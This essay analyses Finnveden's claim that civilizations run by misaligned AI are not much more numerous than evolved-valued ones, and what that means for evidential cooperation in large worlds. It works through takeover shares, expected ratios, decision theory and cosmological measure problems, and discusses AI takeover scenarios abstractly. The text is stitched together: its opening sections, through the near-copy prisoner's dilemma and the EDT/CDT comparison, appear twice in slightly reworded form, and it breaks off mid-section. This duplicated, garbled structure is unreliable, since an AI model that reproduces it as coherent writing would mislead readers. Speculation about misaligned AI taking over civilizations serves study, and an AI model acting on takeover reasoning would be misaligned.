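# How many civilizations might be controlled by misaligned AI, and what this implies for cooperation between civilizations

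## What is being counted, and why would the number matter?

A very large universe could contain many civilizations that never meet. Some would be controlled by the species that evolved there, perhaps with powerful AI working on its behalf, and others by AI with goals its makers never intended. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Lukas Finnveden (2023) says he thinks the AI-controlled civilizations are not, in expectation, significantly more numerous than the others. He concludes that cooperating with them as well would add little to the reasons we already have for helping distant civilizations.

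The kind of cooperation he has in mind is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The proposal is that we should benefit the values of distant agents whose decisions correlate with ours, even though we exchange no messages with them, because our doing so is evidence that they are benefiting our values in turn.

Finnveden argues that the case for cooperating with a misaligned AI is weaker than the case for cooperating with an evolved species, since the AI probably thinks less like us. If the case is weaker and the group is about the same size, including AI-run civilizations can't more than double the value of helping distant civilizations. But if there were a thousand AI-run civilizations for every evolved one, they would carry ten times the weight of the evolved ones even if the case for cooperating with each were a hundred times weaker. So the conclusion depends heavily on the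 count, which that post gives in a single sentence beginning "I think". The count is also an average over his uncertainty (that is what "in expectation" means), so a small chance of an enormous AI majority should affect it according to both the probability and the size of that majority.

### Which civilizations go in which group

Finnveden sorts civilizations by where their values came from. In *Implications of ECL*, an earlier post in the same series, he defines misaligned AI as AI whose values differ greatly from what the evolved species that first created it intended. An evolved species is any population of intelligent beings that natural selection produced, on Earth or elsewhere. An AI that faithfully carries out an alien species' values is therefore aligned, even if those values seem bizarre to us, and its civilization counts as an evolved one.

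Counting evolved-valued and AI-run civilizations does not directly measure how many places in the universe we would like. An evolved-valued civilization is one that its species' values still guide, while an AI-run civilization is one whose resources misaligned AI controls. Suppose machines are turning every planet in two galaxies into crystal lattices. In one galaxy, the builders of the machines had always revered crystals and got exactly what they wanted. In the other, the builders wanted roughly what most humans want, but lost control of a system that turned out to care about crystals. The first galaxy would count as evolved-valued and the second as AI-run, even though a visitor could not tell them apart.

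When AI systems build further AI systems, the words "first created" mean that the comparison is with the species that began the lineage. The definition treats a species as having one intention, so it is unclear how to classify an AI that perfectly serves a single faction. It is also unclear how to classify one that gets its makers' values nearly right. Humanity is, for now, an evolved-valued civilization. It is also a pre-AI civilization, meaning an evolved species that has not yet built AI able to take control.

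Finnveden compares civilizations run by misaligned AI with two different groups, which slightly complicates his argument. When he counts civilizations, he compares them with all civilizations with evolved values, including those that long ago handed their affairs to aligned AI. When he says the case for cooperating with misaligned AI is weaker, he compares it with the case for cooperating with evolved civilizations that have not yet built human-level AI. An ancient civilization with superhuman aligned AI may make decisions quite differently from us, even though its values trace back to natural selection.

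Finnveden gives two reasons for dividing the universe's inhabitants into evolved aliens and AIs. First, evolved aliens probably have minds more like ours than AIs do, and face decisions more like ours, so their choices are more likely to correlate with ours. Second, AI progress on Earth is fast enough, and our ability to align AI uncertain enough, that we may soon have unusual opportunities to benefit or harm the values of misaligned AI. Only the first reason affects how much weight a distant civilization should get, while the second is a reason to think about AI separately whatever the numbers turn out to be.

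He also asks about actors that fit neither description, though his answer is tentative. It seems natural to him that intelligent creatures first evolve and then design other intelligent creatures, which may or may not share their goals. If some parts of the universe work very differently, but they and our part have little effect on each other, he thinks ignoring them does little harm. The exception would be if most of the good we could do by influencing misaligned AI came through its effects on such strange actors. He concedes that his calculations would then leave out most of what matters.

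### Room for many civilizations

Astronomers have found no life beyond Earth, so this discussion depends on the universe extending far beyond what telescopes can see. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017), the paper that introduced ECL, lists several theories on which the universe does extend that far. The least exotic is that space is infinite. Oesterheld quotes the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called this the simplest and most popular cosmological model. A finite universe could also expand and collapse repeatedly, with different civilizations in different cycles. Eternal inflation would produce many separate universes, some with different physical constants. And on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which 10% to 50% of physicists supported in the informal polls Oesterheld cites, there are many branches that cannot interact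 in the relevant way.

ECL requires only that one of these is true and that life arises often enough that the large world isn't mostly empty. It doesn't require certainty that the universe is large. Oesterheld points out that someone who gives a large universe only a 50% chance should still plan mostly for that case, because their choice would then correlate with the choices of many others. Someone who cares about *average* welfare across the universe might instead plan for a small universe, where they would have more influence over the average.

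If space is infinite, there may be infinitely many AI-run civilizations and infinitely many with evolved values, and then "more numerous" has no clear meaning. Finnveden works with a large finite number of civilizations. He says in a footnote that a proper treatment would define a measure over infinitely many possible ones, which is in effect a rule for what share each kind makes up. He expects the rest of the mathematics to still hold.

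### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

None of those civilizations can reach us, but there is an argument that their existence should still affect what we do. It starts with a smaller case. You and a near-copy of yourself sit in separate rooms. The copy has forgotten one of your childhood memories and plays slightly better basketball, but reasons about unusual problems just as you do. Each of you can take $1 for yourself or give the other $3, and each of you cares only about your own money.

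| | Near-copy gives | Near-copy takes |
|---|---|---|
| **You give** | you $3, near-copy $3 | you $0, near-copy $4 |
| **You take** | you $4, near-copy $0 | you $1, near-copy $1 |

The usual argument for taking is that it leaves you a dollar richer whatever the near-copy does. But two players who both follow this argument get $1 each when they could have had $3 each. Because you and the near-copy think alike, if you decide to give, you have very good reason to expect that it will too, and the unequal outcomes in the table become very unlikely.

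How alike must you be? Finnveden's measure of acausal influence, *c*, makes the question exact. With probability *c* the other agent makes the choice analogous to yours, and otherwise its choice is independent of yours. Say that in the independent case the near-copy gives with probability *q*. Then:

- if you give, you expect 3 × [*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*] dollars;
- if you take, you expect 1 + 3 × (1 − *c*)*q* dollars.

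Subtracting cancels *q* and shows that giving is better by 3*c* − 1, so giving is the better choice whenever *c* is above one third. Your choice is evidence about the choice made in the other room but does not affect it, despite the word "influence".

Decision theorists disagree about whether to act on such news. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes this as picking the act *a* that maximizes E(U | A = *a*), the utility you expect given that you do *a*. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you maximize E(U(*a*)), the utility you would expect if something outside you set your act to *a* and changed only the act and its effects. Both expectations come from your own model of the world. For the near-copy game, EDT gives the sum above. CDT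 holds the near-copy's choice fixed, so taking is worth a dollar more, however large *c* is.

The standard objection to EDT imagines a genetic lesion that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smokers then get cancer more often, so a simple reading of EDT implies that you should give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about your genes. Oesterheld gives two replies to a version of this case that replaces smoking with chewing gum. First, he argues that the link between near-copies is different in kind because it comes from their similar reasoning, not from a gene that influences their behavior. He notes that some decision theories recommend both cooperating with copies and chewing the gum. Second, he argues that EDT itself may permit chewing. If the gene works by causing a craving, a decision you reach by reasoning about the statistics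 is only weak evidence about whether you have the gene. I find the second reply more useful for a committed evidentialist, since the first relies on moving to a different theory.

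## What is being counted, and why would the number matter?

A very large universe could contain many civilizations that never meet. In some, the species that evolved there would still set the goals, perhaps with powerful AI working on its behalf. In others, AI with goals its makers never intended would control the resources. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Lukas Finnveden (2023) says he thinks these AI-controlled civilizations are not, in expectation, significantly more numerous than those whose values come from an evolved species. He concludes that also cooperating with the AI-controlled ones would add little to the reasons we already have for helping distant civilizations.

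The kind of cooperation he has in mind, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), involves no communication between the parties. The proposal is that we should promote the values of distant agents whose decisions correlate with ours, because our doing so is evidence that they are promoting our values too.

Finnveden thinks the case for cooperating with a misaligned AI is weaker than the case for cooperating with an evolved species, since the AI probably thinks less like us. If the case is weaker and the two groups are about the same size, including AI-run civilizations can at most double the value of helping distant civilizations. But if there were a thousand AI-run civilizations for every evolved one, they would have ten times the weight even if the case for cooperating with each were a hundred times weaker. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the count, which the post gives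 in a single sentence beginning "I think". That count is an average over his uncertainty (this is what "in expectation" means), so even a small chance of an enormous AI majority should affect it in proportion to both the probability and the size of that majority.

### Which civilizations go in which group

The sorting rule is based on where a civilization's values came from. In *Implications of ECL*, an earlier post in the same series, Finnveden defines misaligned AI as AI whose values differ greatly from what the evolved species that first created it intended. An evolved species is any population of intelligent beings produced by natural selection, on Earth or elsewhere. An AI that faithfully carries out an alien species' values is therefore aligned, even if those values would seem bizarre to us, and its civilization counts as evolved.

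An evolved-valued civilization is one that its species' values still guide, and an AI-run civilization is one whose resources misaligned AI controls. Counting the two groups does not directly measure how many places in the universe we would like. For example, machines might be turning every planet into crystal lattices in two galaxies that a visitor could not tell apart. In one, the builders of the machines had always revered crystals and got exactly what they wanted, so their civilization is evolved-valued. In the other, the builders wanted roughly what most humans want but lost control of a system that turned out to care about crystals, so their civilization is AI-run.

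Where AI systems build further AI systems, the words "first created" mean that the comparison is with the species that built the first one. The definition treats a species as having one intention, so it is unclear how to classify an AI that perfectly serves a single faction. It is also unclear how to classify one that gets its makers' values nearly right. Humanity is, for now, an evolved-valued civilization. It is also a pre-AI civilization, meaning an evolved species that has not yet built AI able to take control.

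Finnveden's argument uses two different comparison groups. When he counts, he compares the number of civilizations run by misaligned AI with the number of all civilizations with evolved values, including any that long ago handed their affairs to aligned AI. When he says the case for cooperating with misaligned AI is weaker, he compares it with the case for cooperating with evolved civilizations that have not yet built human-level AI. The difference matters because an ancient civilization with superhuman aligned AI may make decisions very differently from us, even though its values trace back to natural selection.

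Finnveden gives two reasons for splitting the universe's inhabitants this way. The first is that evolved aliens are probably more like us than AIs are, both in their minds and in the decisions they face, so their choices are more likely to correlate with ours. The second is that AI progress on Earth is fast enough, and our ability to align AI uncertain enough, that we may soon have unusual opportunities to benefit or harm the values of misaligned AI. Only the first reason bears on how much weight a distant civilization should get. The second is a reason to think about AI separately whatever the numbers turn out to be.

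Some actors might fit neither description, though it seems natural to Finnveden, tentatively, that intelligent creatures first evolve and then design other intelligent creatures, which may or may not share their goals. If some parts of the universe work very differently, he thinks we lose little by ignoring them as long as they and we have little effect on each other. He concedes that his calculations would leave out most of the benefit if influencing misaligned AI did good mainly through the AI's effects on these unusual actors.

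### Room for many civilizations

Astronomers have found no life beyond Earth, so the discussion depends on the universe extending far beyond what telescopes can see. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017), which introduced ECL, collects several theories on which it does. The least exotic is that space is infinite. In 2003 the cosmologist Max Tegmark, whom Oesterheld quotes, called this the simplest and most popular model. A finite universe could also expand and collapse repeatedly, with different civilizations in different cycles. Eternal inflation would produce many separate universes, some with different physical constants. And the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which between 10% and 50% of physicists supported in the tentative polls Oesterheld cites, implies a vast number of parallel branches.

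ECL needs only one of these to be true, along with life arising often enough that the large universe isn't mostly empty. Oesterheld points out that even someone who gives a large universe only a 50% chance should still plan mostly for that case, since their decision matters far more if many other agents are deciding along with them. But someone who cares about *average* welfare across the universe might plan for a small universe, where they would have more influence over the average.

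If space is infinite, there may be infinitely many civilizations run by AI and infinitely many with evolved values, and then "more numerous" has no clear meaning. Finnveden works with a large finite number. He says in a footnote that a proper treatment would define a measure over infinitely many possible civilizations, in effect a rule for what share each kind makes up. He expects the rest of the mathematics to still hold with that change.

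### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

None of those civilizations can reach us, but there is an argument that their existence should still affect what we do. It begins with a much smaller case, in which you and a near-copy of yourself sit in separate rooms. Your near-copy has forgotten one of your childhood memories and plays slightly better basketball, but reasons about unusual problems just as you do. Each of you can either take $1 or give the other $3, and each of you cares only about your own money.

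| | Near-copy gives | Near-copy takes |
|---|---|---|
| **You give** | you $3, near-copy $3 | you $0, near-copy $4 |
| **You take** | you $4, near-copy $0 | you $1, near-copy $1 |

You end up a dollar richer by taking, whatever the near-copy does. That is the usual argument for taking, but two players who both follow it leave with $1 each when they could have had $3 each. Because you and the near-copy think alike, if you decide to give, you have strong reason to expect that it is deciding to give too. The unequal outcomes in the table are therefore very unlikely.

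How alike must you be? Finnveden's measure of acausal influence, *c*, makes the question exact. With probability *c* the other agent makes the choice analogous to yours, and otherwise its choice is independent of yours. Say that in the independent case the near-copy gives with probability *q*. Then:

- if you give, you expect 3 × [*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*] dollars;
- if you take, you expect 1 + 3 × (1 − *c*)*q* dollars.

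When we subtract, *q* cancels and giving is better by 3*c* − 1, so giving is the better choice whenever *c* is above one third. "Influence" here means only that your choice is evidence about the other choice, since nothing passes between the rooms.

Decision theorists disagree about whether to act on such news. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes this as choosing the act *a* that maximizes E(U | A = *a*), the utility you expect given that you do *a*. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you maximize E(U(*a*)), the utility you would expect if an outside intervention set your act to *a* and changed only that act and its effects. Both expectations come from your own model of the world. In the near-copy game, EDT gives the sum above. CDT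 holds the near-copy's choice fixed, so taking is better by a dollar however large *c* is.

The standard objection to EDT involves a genetic lesion that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smokers therefore get cancer more often, so a simple reading of EDT recommends giving up a harmless pleasure just to avoid evidence that you have the lesion. Oesterheld answers a version of this case with chewing gum in place of smoking. He argues that the correlation between near-copies is different in kind, because it comes from their similar reasoning and not from a gene that influences their choices. Some decision theories therefore cooperate with copies and still chew the gum. He also argues that EDT itself may permit chewing. If the gene works by causing a craving, a decision you reach by reasoning about the study tells you little about whether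 you have the gene. This second reply suits a committed evidentialist better, because the first relies on adopting a different decision theory.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the best-known test of the two theories. A predictor examines you, then puts $1 million in an opaque box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to also take a transparent box containing $1,000. EDT favors taking only the opaque box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. CDT favors taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years without a consensus and sides with CDT. He applies the same reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma and concludes that, on the usual assumptions about what the players want, they shouldn't cooperate. He allows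 that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts, in which case even CDT favors taking one box, because you might be the simulation. This exception doesn't support ECL, which doesn't depend on anyone simulating us. In a survey that Oesterheld reports, about 30% of philosophers took both boxes and about 20% took one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

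### From one near-copy to many strangers

Aliens are not near-copies of anyone on Earth, so *c* for any one of them may be tiny. Oesterheld argues that there are a great many of them, so cooperating can still be worthwhile. He adapts a game from Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the word "superrationality" for this sort of cooperation. Twenty players each choose, without communicating, between adding $2 to every other player's payoff and adding $5 to their own. Each player gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If *c* is the same for each of the other nineteen players, cooperating brings an expected 38*c* dollars at a cost of $5, so it is worthwhile once *c* exceeds about 13%. With a million other players, the threshold would be 0.00025%.

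Most real people don't play this way. When Hofstadter tried a version on his friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated, several of them for reasons that had nothing to do with correlation. Oesterheld infers from such evidence that superrational reasoners don't correlate strongly with the average person. So he supposes, for illustration, that 99.99% of agents in the universe don't correlate with us at all. If a billion remain, and our cooperating makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we should expect ten million more cooperators. He denies that this is a gamble, because with a billion largely independent decisions some such result is close to certain. But his argument depends on that independence. If one doubtful assumption determined whether we correlate with all of these agents or with none, cooperating would be a gamble.

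In the universe at large, the payoffs are benefits to what agents value. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and your region has little suffering left. You could reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 to you, or build a flourishing society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Somewhere an art-lover may face the reverse choice, in a world that already has plenty of interesting things but also a lot of neglected misery. If she reasons as you do, your choice to help her values is evidence that she will help yours, and both of you get more of what you value. Oesterheld argues that the agent you help need not be the one who helps you, as long as agents who can help you think the same way about those they can help. Agents also don't need to verify each other's choices. In an *invitation to comment on a draft* of the paper, he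 wrote that you don't need to check what your copy did if you know beforehand that it reasons like you.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives a formula that shows where the head count comes in. He groups agents into types, each a set of values together with a situation. If the contributions of different agents simply add up, an agent of type *t* expects

EU(*t*) = u(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ p(*t′* | *t*) × u(*t′*, *t*)

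where *n* is the number of agents, p(*t′* | *t*) is the probability, by *t*'s lights, that any given other agent is of type *t′*, and u(*t′*, *t*) is how much good an agent of type *t′* does for *t*'s values. The term before the sum is what the agent achieves for itself, and when *n* is large it hardly matters. What remains is a trade-off. A compromise pays if you gain more from other types' cooperation than you lose from your own type's compromising, with both sides weighted by how common you take those types to be. A type that you think is rare can do little for you. A type that you think is common can do a lot, as long as its choices go along with yours, and Treutlein folds doubts on that score into the same weights. Whether misaligned AIs pass that test is uncertain.

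ECL remains a small research topic. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did some of this work under the older name "multiverse-wide superrationality". CLR still maintains a reading list, but its *Overview* says the subject is not currently among its priorities.

### Who the argument is for

ECL gives no reason to act to people who care only about what they can causally affect. Finnveden writes for people with what he calls universe-wide values. You have such values if, once you granted that your choices had a large enough acausal effect on places no signal from here will ever reach, that effect would dominate your decision. He thinks it is more realistic that most people hold a mixture of values, in which case the argument applies only to the universe-wide part. That part may be small. Oesterheld observes that most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby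 pond but give little to charities that work far away, and they may care even less about other universes.

A convinced causal decision theorist can stop here too, with a small qualification. If you expected someone to copy you tomorrow, CDT would recommend committing today to cooperate with the copies, because your commitment would cause them to cooperate as well. Oesterheld points out that this argument doesn't apply to civilizations whose resemblance to us has nothing to do with our future selves, though a weaker version holds under the many-worlds interpretation. The number can also matter to people who aren't evidentialists, since Treutlein lists functional decision theory and some variants of CDT among the theories that recommend cooperating with an identical agent. Readers who can't decide between the theories can't easily ignore the number of correlated agents either, because it multiplies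 the stakes if EDT is right.

Distant civilizations have to pass the same tests. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that cooperating with causal decision theorists one cannot affect would be foolish, because they would not return the favor. Civilizations with purely local values have no reason to cooperate analogous to ours, so Finnveden sets *c* to zero for them, which removes them from his formulas however many there are. He also allows that misaligned AIs might, by default, lack universe-wide values or any sympathy for ECL. So even if AIs run a great many civilizations, very few of those could matter to this argument.

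## How does the number of AI-run civilizations compare with the number of evolved ones?

Finnveden gives no derivation for his estimate, so the one below is a reconstruction, and he may have had other reasons in mind. Suppose that *N* species across the universe reach advanced AI, meaning AI able to take control, and that a share *p* of them lose control to misaligned AI. Call *p* the takeover share. If each species ends up as exactly one civilization, there are *pN* AI-run civilizations and (1 − *p*)*N* evolved-valued ones. Dividing the AI-run number by the evolved-valued number gives the number ratio:

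*R* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

*N* cancels, so *R* doesn't depend on how common intelligent life is. The table shows what happens to 1,000 species.

| Takeover share *p* | AI-run | Evolved-valued | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 900 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| 90% | 900 | 100 | 9 |
| 99% | 990 | 10 | 99 |

When takeovers are nearly universal, *R* depends almost entirely on how many species avoid one. As *p* rises from 98% to 99%, the number of AI-run civilizations barely changes, but the number of civilizations with evolved values halves, so *R* rises from 49 to 99.

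Finnveden's phrase "significantly larger" is vague, and his post gives no figure for *p*. If he would accept an AI majority of two to one, *p* can be as high as two thirds, and if he would accept ten to one, it can be about 91%. A majority of a thousand to one would require *p* to be 99.9%. So on a literal reading, he is claiming that a fair share of species keep control of their AI.

### Every misaligned AI had makers

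AI-run civilizations can also be compared with the pre-AI civilizations that came before them. By Finnveden's definition, every misaligned AI traces back to an evolved species. All 1,000 species in the table were once pre-AI civilizations, so at most 1,000 AI-run civilizations can come after them, whatever the value of *p*. At *p* = 99%, there are 99 AI-run civilizations for every surviving evolved-valued one, but only 990 for every 1,000 pre-AI civilizations.

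Finnveden refers to "civilizations with values that come from evolved species" in his premise about numbers, but to pre-AI civilizations in his premise about cooperation. He concludes that misaligned AIs are a group "similarly-large to the group that we already cared about", but doesn't say which of these two groups he means.

If he means pre-AI civilizations, the AI-run ones can't outnumber them. Since he also thinks the case for cooperating with each AI is weaker, including AIs can't double the value of helping distant civilizations, whatever *p* is. If he means the civilizations that kept their evolved values to the end, that conclusion can be wrong. For example, at *p* = 99%, including AIs would more than double the value unless the case for cooperating with each AI was at least 99 times weaker.

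The pre-AI reading fits the rest of his model better. He is asking how much we should care about making misaligned AI behave well toward distant civilizations. His example of a civilization in a position like ours is one deciding how to divide its priorities between aligning its AI and making AI cooperative. Only species that haven't yet lost or handed over control face that decision, including those that will later fail to align their AI. On this reading his premise about numbers is close to simple arithmetic, which may be why he states it briefly. But the sentence on its own more naturally describes civilizations that still have evolved values, including ancient ones with aligned AI.

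The limit of one AI-run civilization per pre-AI civilization applies only when counting all civilizations that ever exist. At any given moment, there could be far more AI-run civilizations than pre-AI ones, because a species might spend only a few thousand years between inventing writing and building advanced AI, while an AI-run civilization might last for billions of years. Counting over all of history makes more sense for ECL, because two decisions can correlate even if they happen a billion years apart.

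### Expected numbers and expected ratios

Finnveden's claim is about the numbers "in expectation", and it is easy to average the wrong quantity when calculating them. Suppose you think *p* is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and 1,000 species reach advanced AI.

| | If *p* = 10% | If *p* = 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run civilizations | 100 | 900 | 500 |
| Evolved-valued civilizations | 900 | 100 | 500 |
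| AI-run per evolved-valued | 0.11 | 9 | 4.6 |
| Evolved-valued per AI-run | 9 | 0.11 | 4.6 |

You expect 500 civilizations of each kind, so the ratio of the expected numbers is 1. The average of the two ratios is about 4.6, but it is also about 4.6 if you divide the other way round, as the last row shows. If you used the average ratio to compare the groups, you would therefore conclude that each outnumbers the other. The average is high only because one of the two cases has very few civilizations to divide by.

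Expected-value reasoning uses the expected numbers because the benefits come from individual civilizations. If each cooperating civilization, of either kind, is worth one unit to you, you expect 500 units from AI-run civilizations and 500 from evolved-valued ones, without working out a ratio in either case. Finnveden's and Treutlein's models both add up benefits civilization by civilization in this way. As long as *N* is fixed, the only thing you need to know about your uncertainty is your average *p*, which you can put into the formula for *R*.

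This greatly limits the effect of remote possibilities. Suppose someone is 99% sure that *p* is 50% but gives a 1% chance to its being 99.99%, which would mean 9,999 AI-run civilizations for every evolved-valued one. Their average ratio is about 101, but the ratio of their expected numbers is only 1.02, because raising *p* from 50% even to 100% would add only 500 AI-run civilizations per 1,000. For the same reason, anyone who gives at least a 10% chance to *p* being 50% or lower can't consistently expect more than 19 AI-run civilizations for every evolved-valued one.

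Uncertainty about *N* can change the result if *N* and *p* are correlated. Suppose there are either 1,000 species with a takeover share of 10% or 10,000 with a share of 90%, both equally likely. The expected numbers are then 4,550 AI-run civilizations and 950 evolved-valued ones, a ratio of 4.8, because the more crowded universe contributes more civilizations to both averages. I know of no good reason to think that takeovers are more or less common in crowded universes, but someone who found one would have to adjust the ratio.

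Treutlein points out that his assumption of additive values, under which benefits can be summed, excludes people who care about average happiness across the universe or for whom some good has diminishing returns across the universe. Someone who cares about averages would care more about the *share* of civilizations that AI runs. In the example with uncertain *N*, that share is 10% or 90%, so its average is 50%, even though AI-run civilizations make up 83% of the expected total.

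### When one species doesn't make one civilization

The formula for *R* assumes that every species reaches advanced AI and then becomes exactly one civilization. Each part of this assumption could be wrong, and the errors could make *R* too high or too low.

Some species may never build advanced AI, because they die out first, lack the means or decide against it. Let *q* be the share of all evolved species that do reach it. If the others count as evolved-valued civilizations, then

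*R* = *qp* / (1 − *qp*)

If *q* is 50%, AI-run civilizations can't be in the majority even if every species that builds advanced AI loses control of it. With *q* = 50% and *p* = 90%, *R* falls from 9 to 0.82. It is less clear how to count species that destroy themselves early. They belong in a count of pre-AI civilizations, because they had evolved values and may have faced decisions like ours, but not in a count of civilizations that still control resources. The count should also be by species rather than by planet, since Finnveden thinks intelligence would be fairly likely to evolve again on Earth if humans went extinct.

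A species might also lose control to several AIs at once. A discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, includes the claim that two misaligned AIs would probably have different goals if training in effect picks each one's goals at random from the many that are compatible with good performance. A commenter there doubts that this is obvious, and AIs that came out of very similar training might well end up with similar goals. But suppose that an average takeover produces *m* separate AI-run civilizations, while an average species that keeps control produces *s* evolved-valued ones. Then

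*R* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*m* / *s*)

With *p* = 50%, *m* = 10 and *s* = 1, our 1,000 species produce 5,000 AI-run civilizations and 500 evolved-valued ones. That is five AI-run civilizations for every pre-AI one, so the limit from the previous comparison no longer holds. But evolved species can split up too. Humanity is already divided into many states and factions with different values, and could take those divisions to other stars. Splitting changes *R* only if *m* and *s* differ, and it isn't obvious which would be larger. An AI that can copy its goals exactly might stay united more easily than a species can, but a takeover during a race between several developers might leave several AIs in charge.

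Remote possibilities matter much more for *m* than for *p*, because *p* can't exceed 100% and *m* has no such limit. If there is a 1% chance that takeovers produce 10,000 civilizations each, and otherwise they produce one, the expected value of *m* is about 101. This is the most plausible way for a small probability to give AI-run civilizations a huge majority in expectation. However, 10,000 fragments of a civilization have no more resources in total than the original did, so counting each one equally may overstate their importance. Finnveden refers to a "power-weighted" number of actors when he compares how many agents share different values.

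Colonies raise a similar problem. An AI could send copies of itself to a thousand stars, and we could count the result as one civilization or a thousand. If the copies have the same goals and reason in the same way, they will make the same decisions, so it seems sensible to count them as one. The same rule should then apply to the colonies of evolved species. If the copies' goals later diverge, there is a better case for counting them separately.

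Finally, the species and the AI may share control. Finnveden suggests that a misaligned AI with sympathy for ECL might give humanity "a solar-system-sized utopia" instead of killing everyone. Human values would still guide that solar system while the AI controlled everything else within reach. If we count the two parts separately, and a share *g* of takeovers end like this, then

*R* = *p* / (1 − *p* + *gp*)

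At *p* = 99%, one such settlement in every ten takeovers is enough to reduce *R* from 99 to about 9. If every takeover left one, *R* would equal *p*, and AI-run civilizations could never be in the majority. I would not read much into this result, because it counts a single solar system the same as an AI that may control billions of them. But it does show that when control is mixed, the answer depends more on how we count civilizations than on what happened.

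### Actors in neither group

Finnveden admits that some actors may be neither evolved species nor misaligned AIs. One example from cosmology is Boltzmann brains, which are observers that arise from random thermal or quantum fluctuations. According to *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013), some ways of counting observers in an infinite universe imply that Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber observers like us. A lone brain that formed by chance did not evolve, and nobody designed it. But the same fluctuations could in principle produce a solar system in which life then evolves, and its inhabitants would count as an evolved species.

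Lone Boltzmann brains make little difference to ECL, however many there are. A brain that exists for a moment has no resources to share and no decision to make that resembles ours, so our acausal influence on it is zero. Physicists also tend to count it as evidence against a method of counting observers if the method implies that a large majority are Boltzmann brains. According to the 2013 work, such a method can't be trusted for any prediction.

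Actors that last long enough to do things are harder to dismiss. A species might build an AI to be free to choose its own values. Because its makers intended no particular values, it would be odd to call the AI misaligned, and just as odd to say that it carries on the species' values. Creatures might also evolve by natural selection inside another species' computer simulation. Such actors don't change *R*, which compares only two groups. But if they were very numerous and we already had reason to cooperate with them, adding AI-run civilizations would increase the total number of potential cooperation partners by a smaller proportion than *R* suggests.

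### Counting in an infinite universe

All the numbers so far have been finite. But Treutlein notes that if the universe is large enough for ECL, it is most likely infinite, and then *R* may be infinity divided by infinity.

*Eternal inflation and its implications* explains the problem using whole numbers. In their usual order, half of them are odd. But you could list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. Every number still appears exactly once, but if you stop anywhere far along the list, about two thirds of the numbers so far will be odd. With infinitely many civilizations of both kinds, you could likewise list them so that *R* came out as 2, or as 1,000. To give the ratio a meaning, you need a rule for the order in which to count, or more generally what cosmologists call a measure.

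Rules that look equally natural can give opposite answers. *Measure and Probability in Cosmology* (2012) describes two calculations of the probability that the early universe went through a long period of inflation, or extremely rapid expansion. Gibbons and Turok found that the probability was tiny, while Carroll and Tam found that it was very close to 1. Their results differed because they used different methods to make the same infinite set of possibilities finite.

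One rule is to pick a moment and count everything that exists by then. Under eternal inflation, this rule would settle the comparison between AI-run and pre-AI civilizations without any information about *p*. On the figures in *Eternal inflation and its implications*, the number of universes grows every second by a factor of *e* to the power of 10³⁷, so almost all universes counted are extremely young. Civilizations at any given stage of development then vastly outnumber those that are even one second further along. A species has to exist before its AI can take over, so pre-AI civilizations would vastly outnumber AI-run ones. The paper calls this the youngness paradox and takes it as a sign that the rule is wrong.

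The comparison is easier if space is infinite, the same physics holds everywhere, and each species independently has the same probability *p* of losing control. If you then fix the order of counting without looking at which species lost control, the share that did will almost certainly settle at *p*. This follows from the strong law of large numbers, which *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) discusses for random strings of digits. Counting outward from Earth or from any other planet would therefore give *R* = *p*/(1 − *p*). The odd-number trick works only because it sorts the numbers by the property being measured. Counting by time has a similar flaw, since takeovers come late in a species' history.

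Cosmologists don't agree on how far the real universe is from this easier case. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) says that most approaches to the measure problem lead to similar conclusions, and that the problem is less severe if every region ends up in the same vacuum state. *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (2012) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, since the only measures found to satisfy its axioms were unacceptable for other reasons. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) still describes the problem as unsolved. Until it is solved, even knowing *p* exactly might not be enough to determine *R* in an eternally inflating universe.

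## What share of species lose control to their AI?

We have never observed another species building AI. Apart from what we can infer from seeing no alien civilizations, every estimate of the takeover share *p* starts from humanity, a single species that hasn't yet built AI able to take control. Estimates of humanity's own risk run from a few percent to well over half, and most of them are for something slightly different from the probability that we lose control to our AI.

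### Estimates for humanity

The most recent large set of answers comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published the round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

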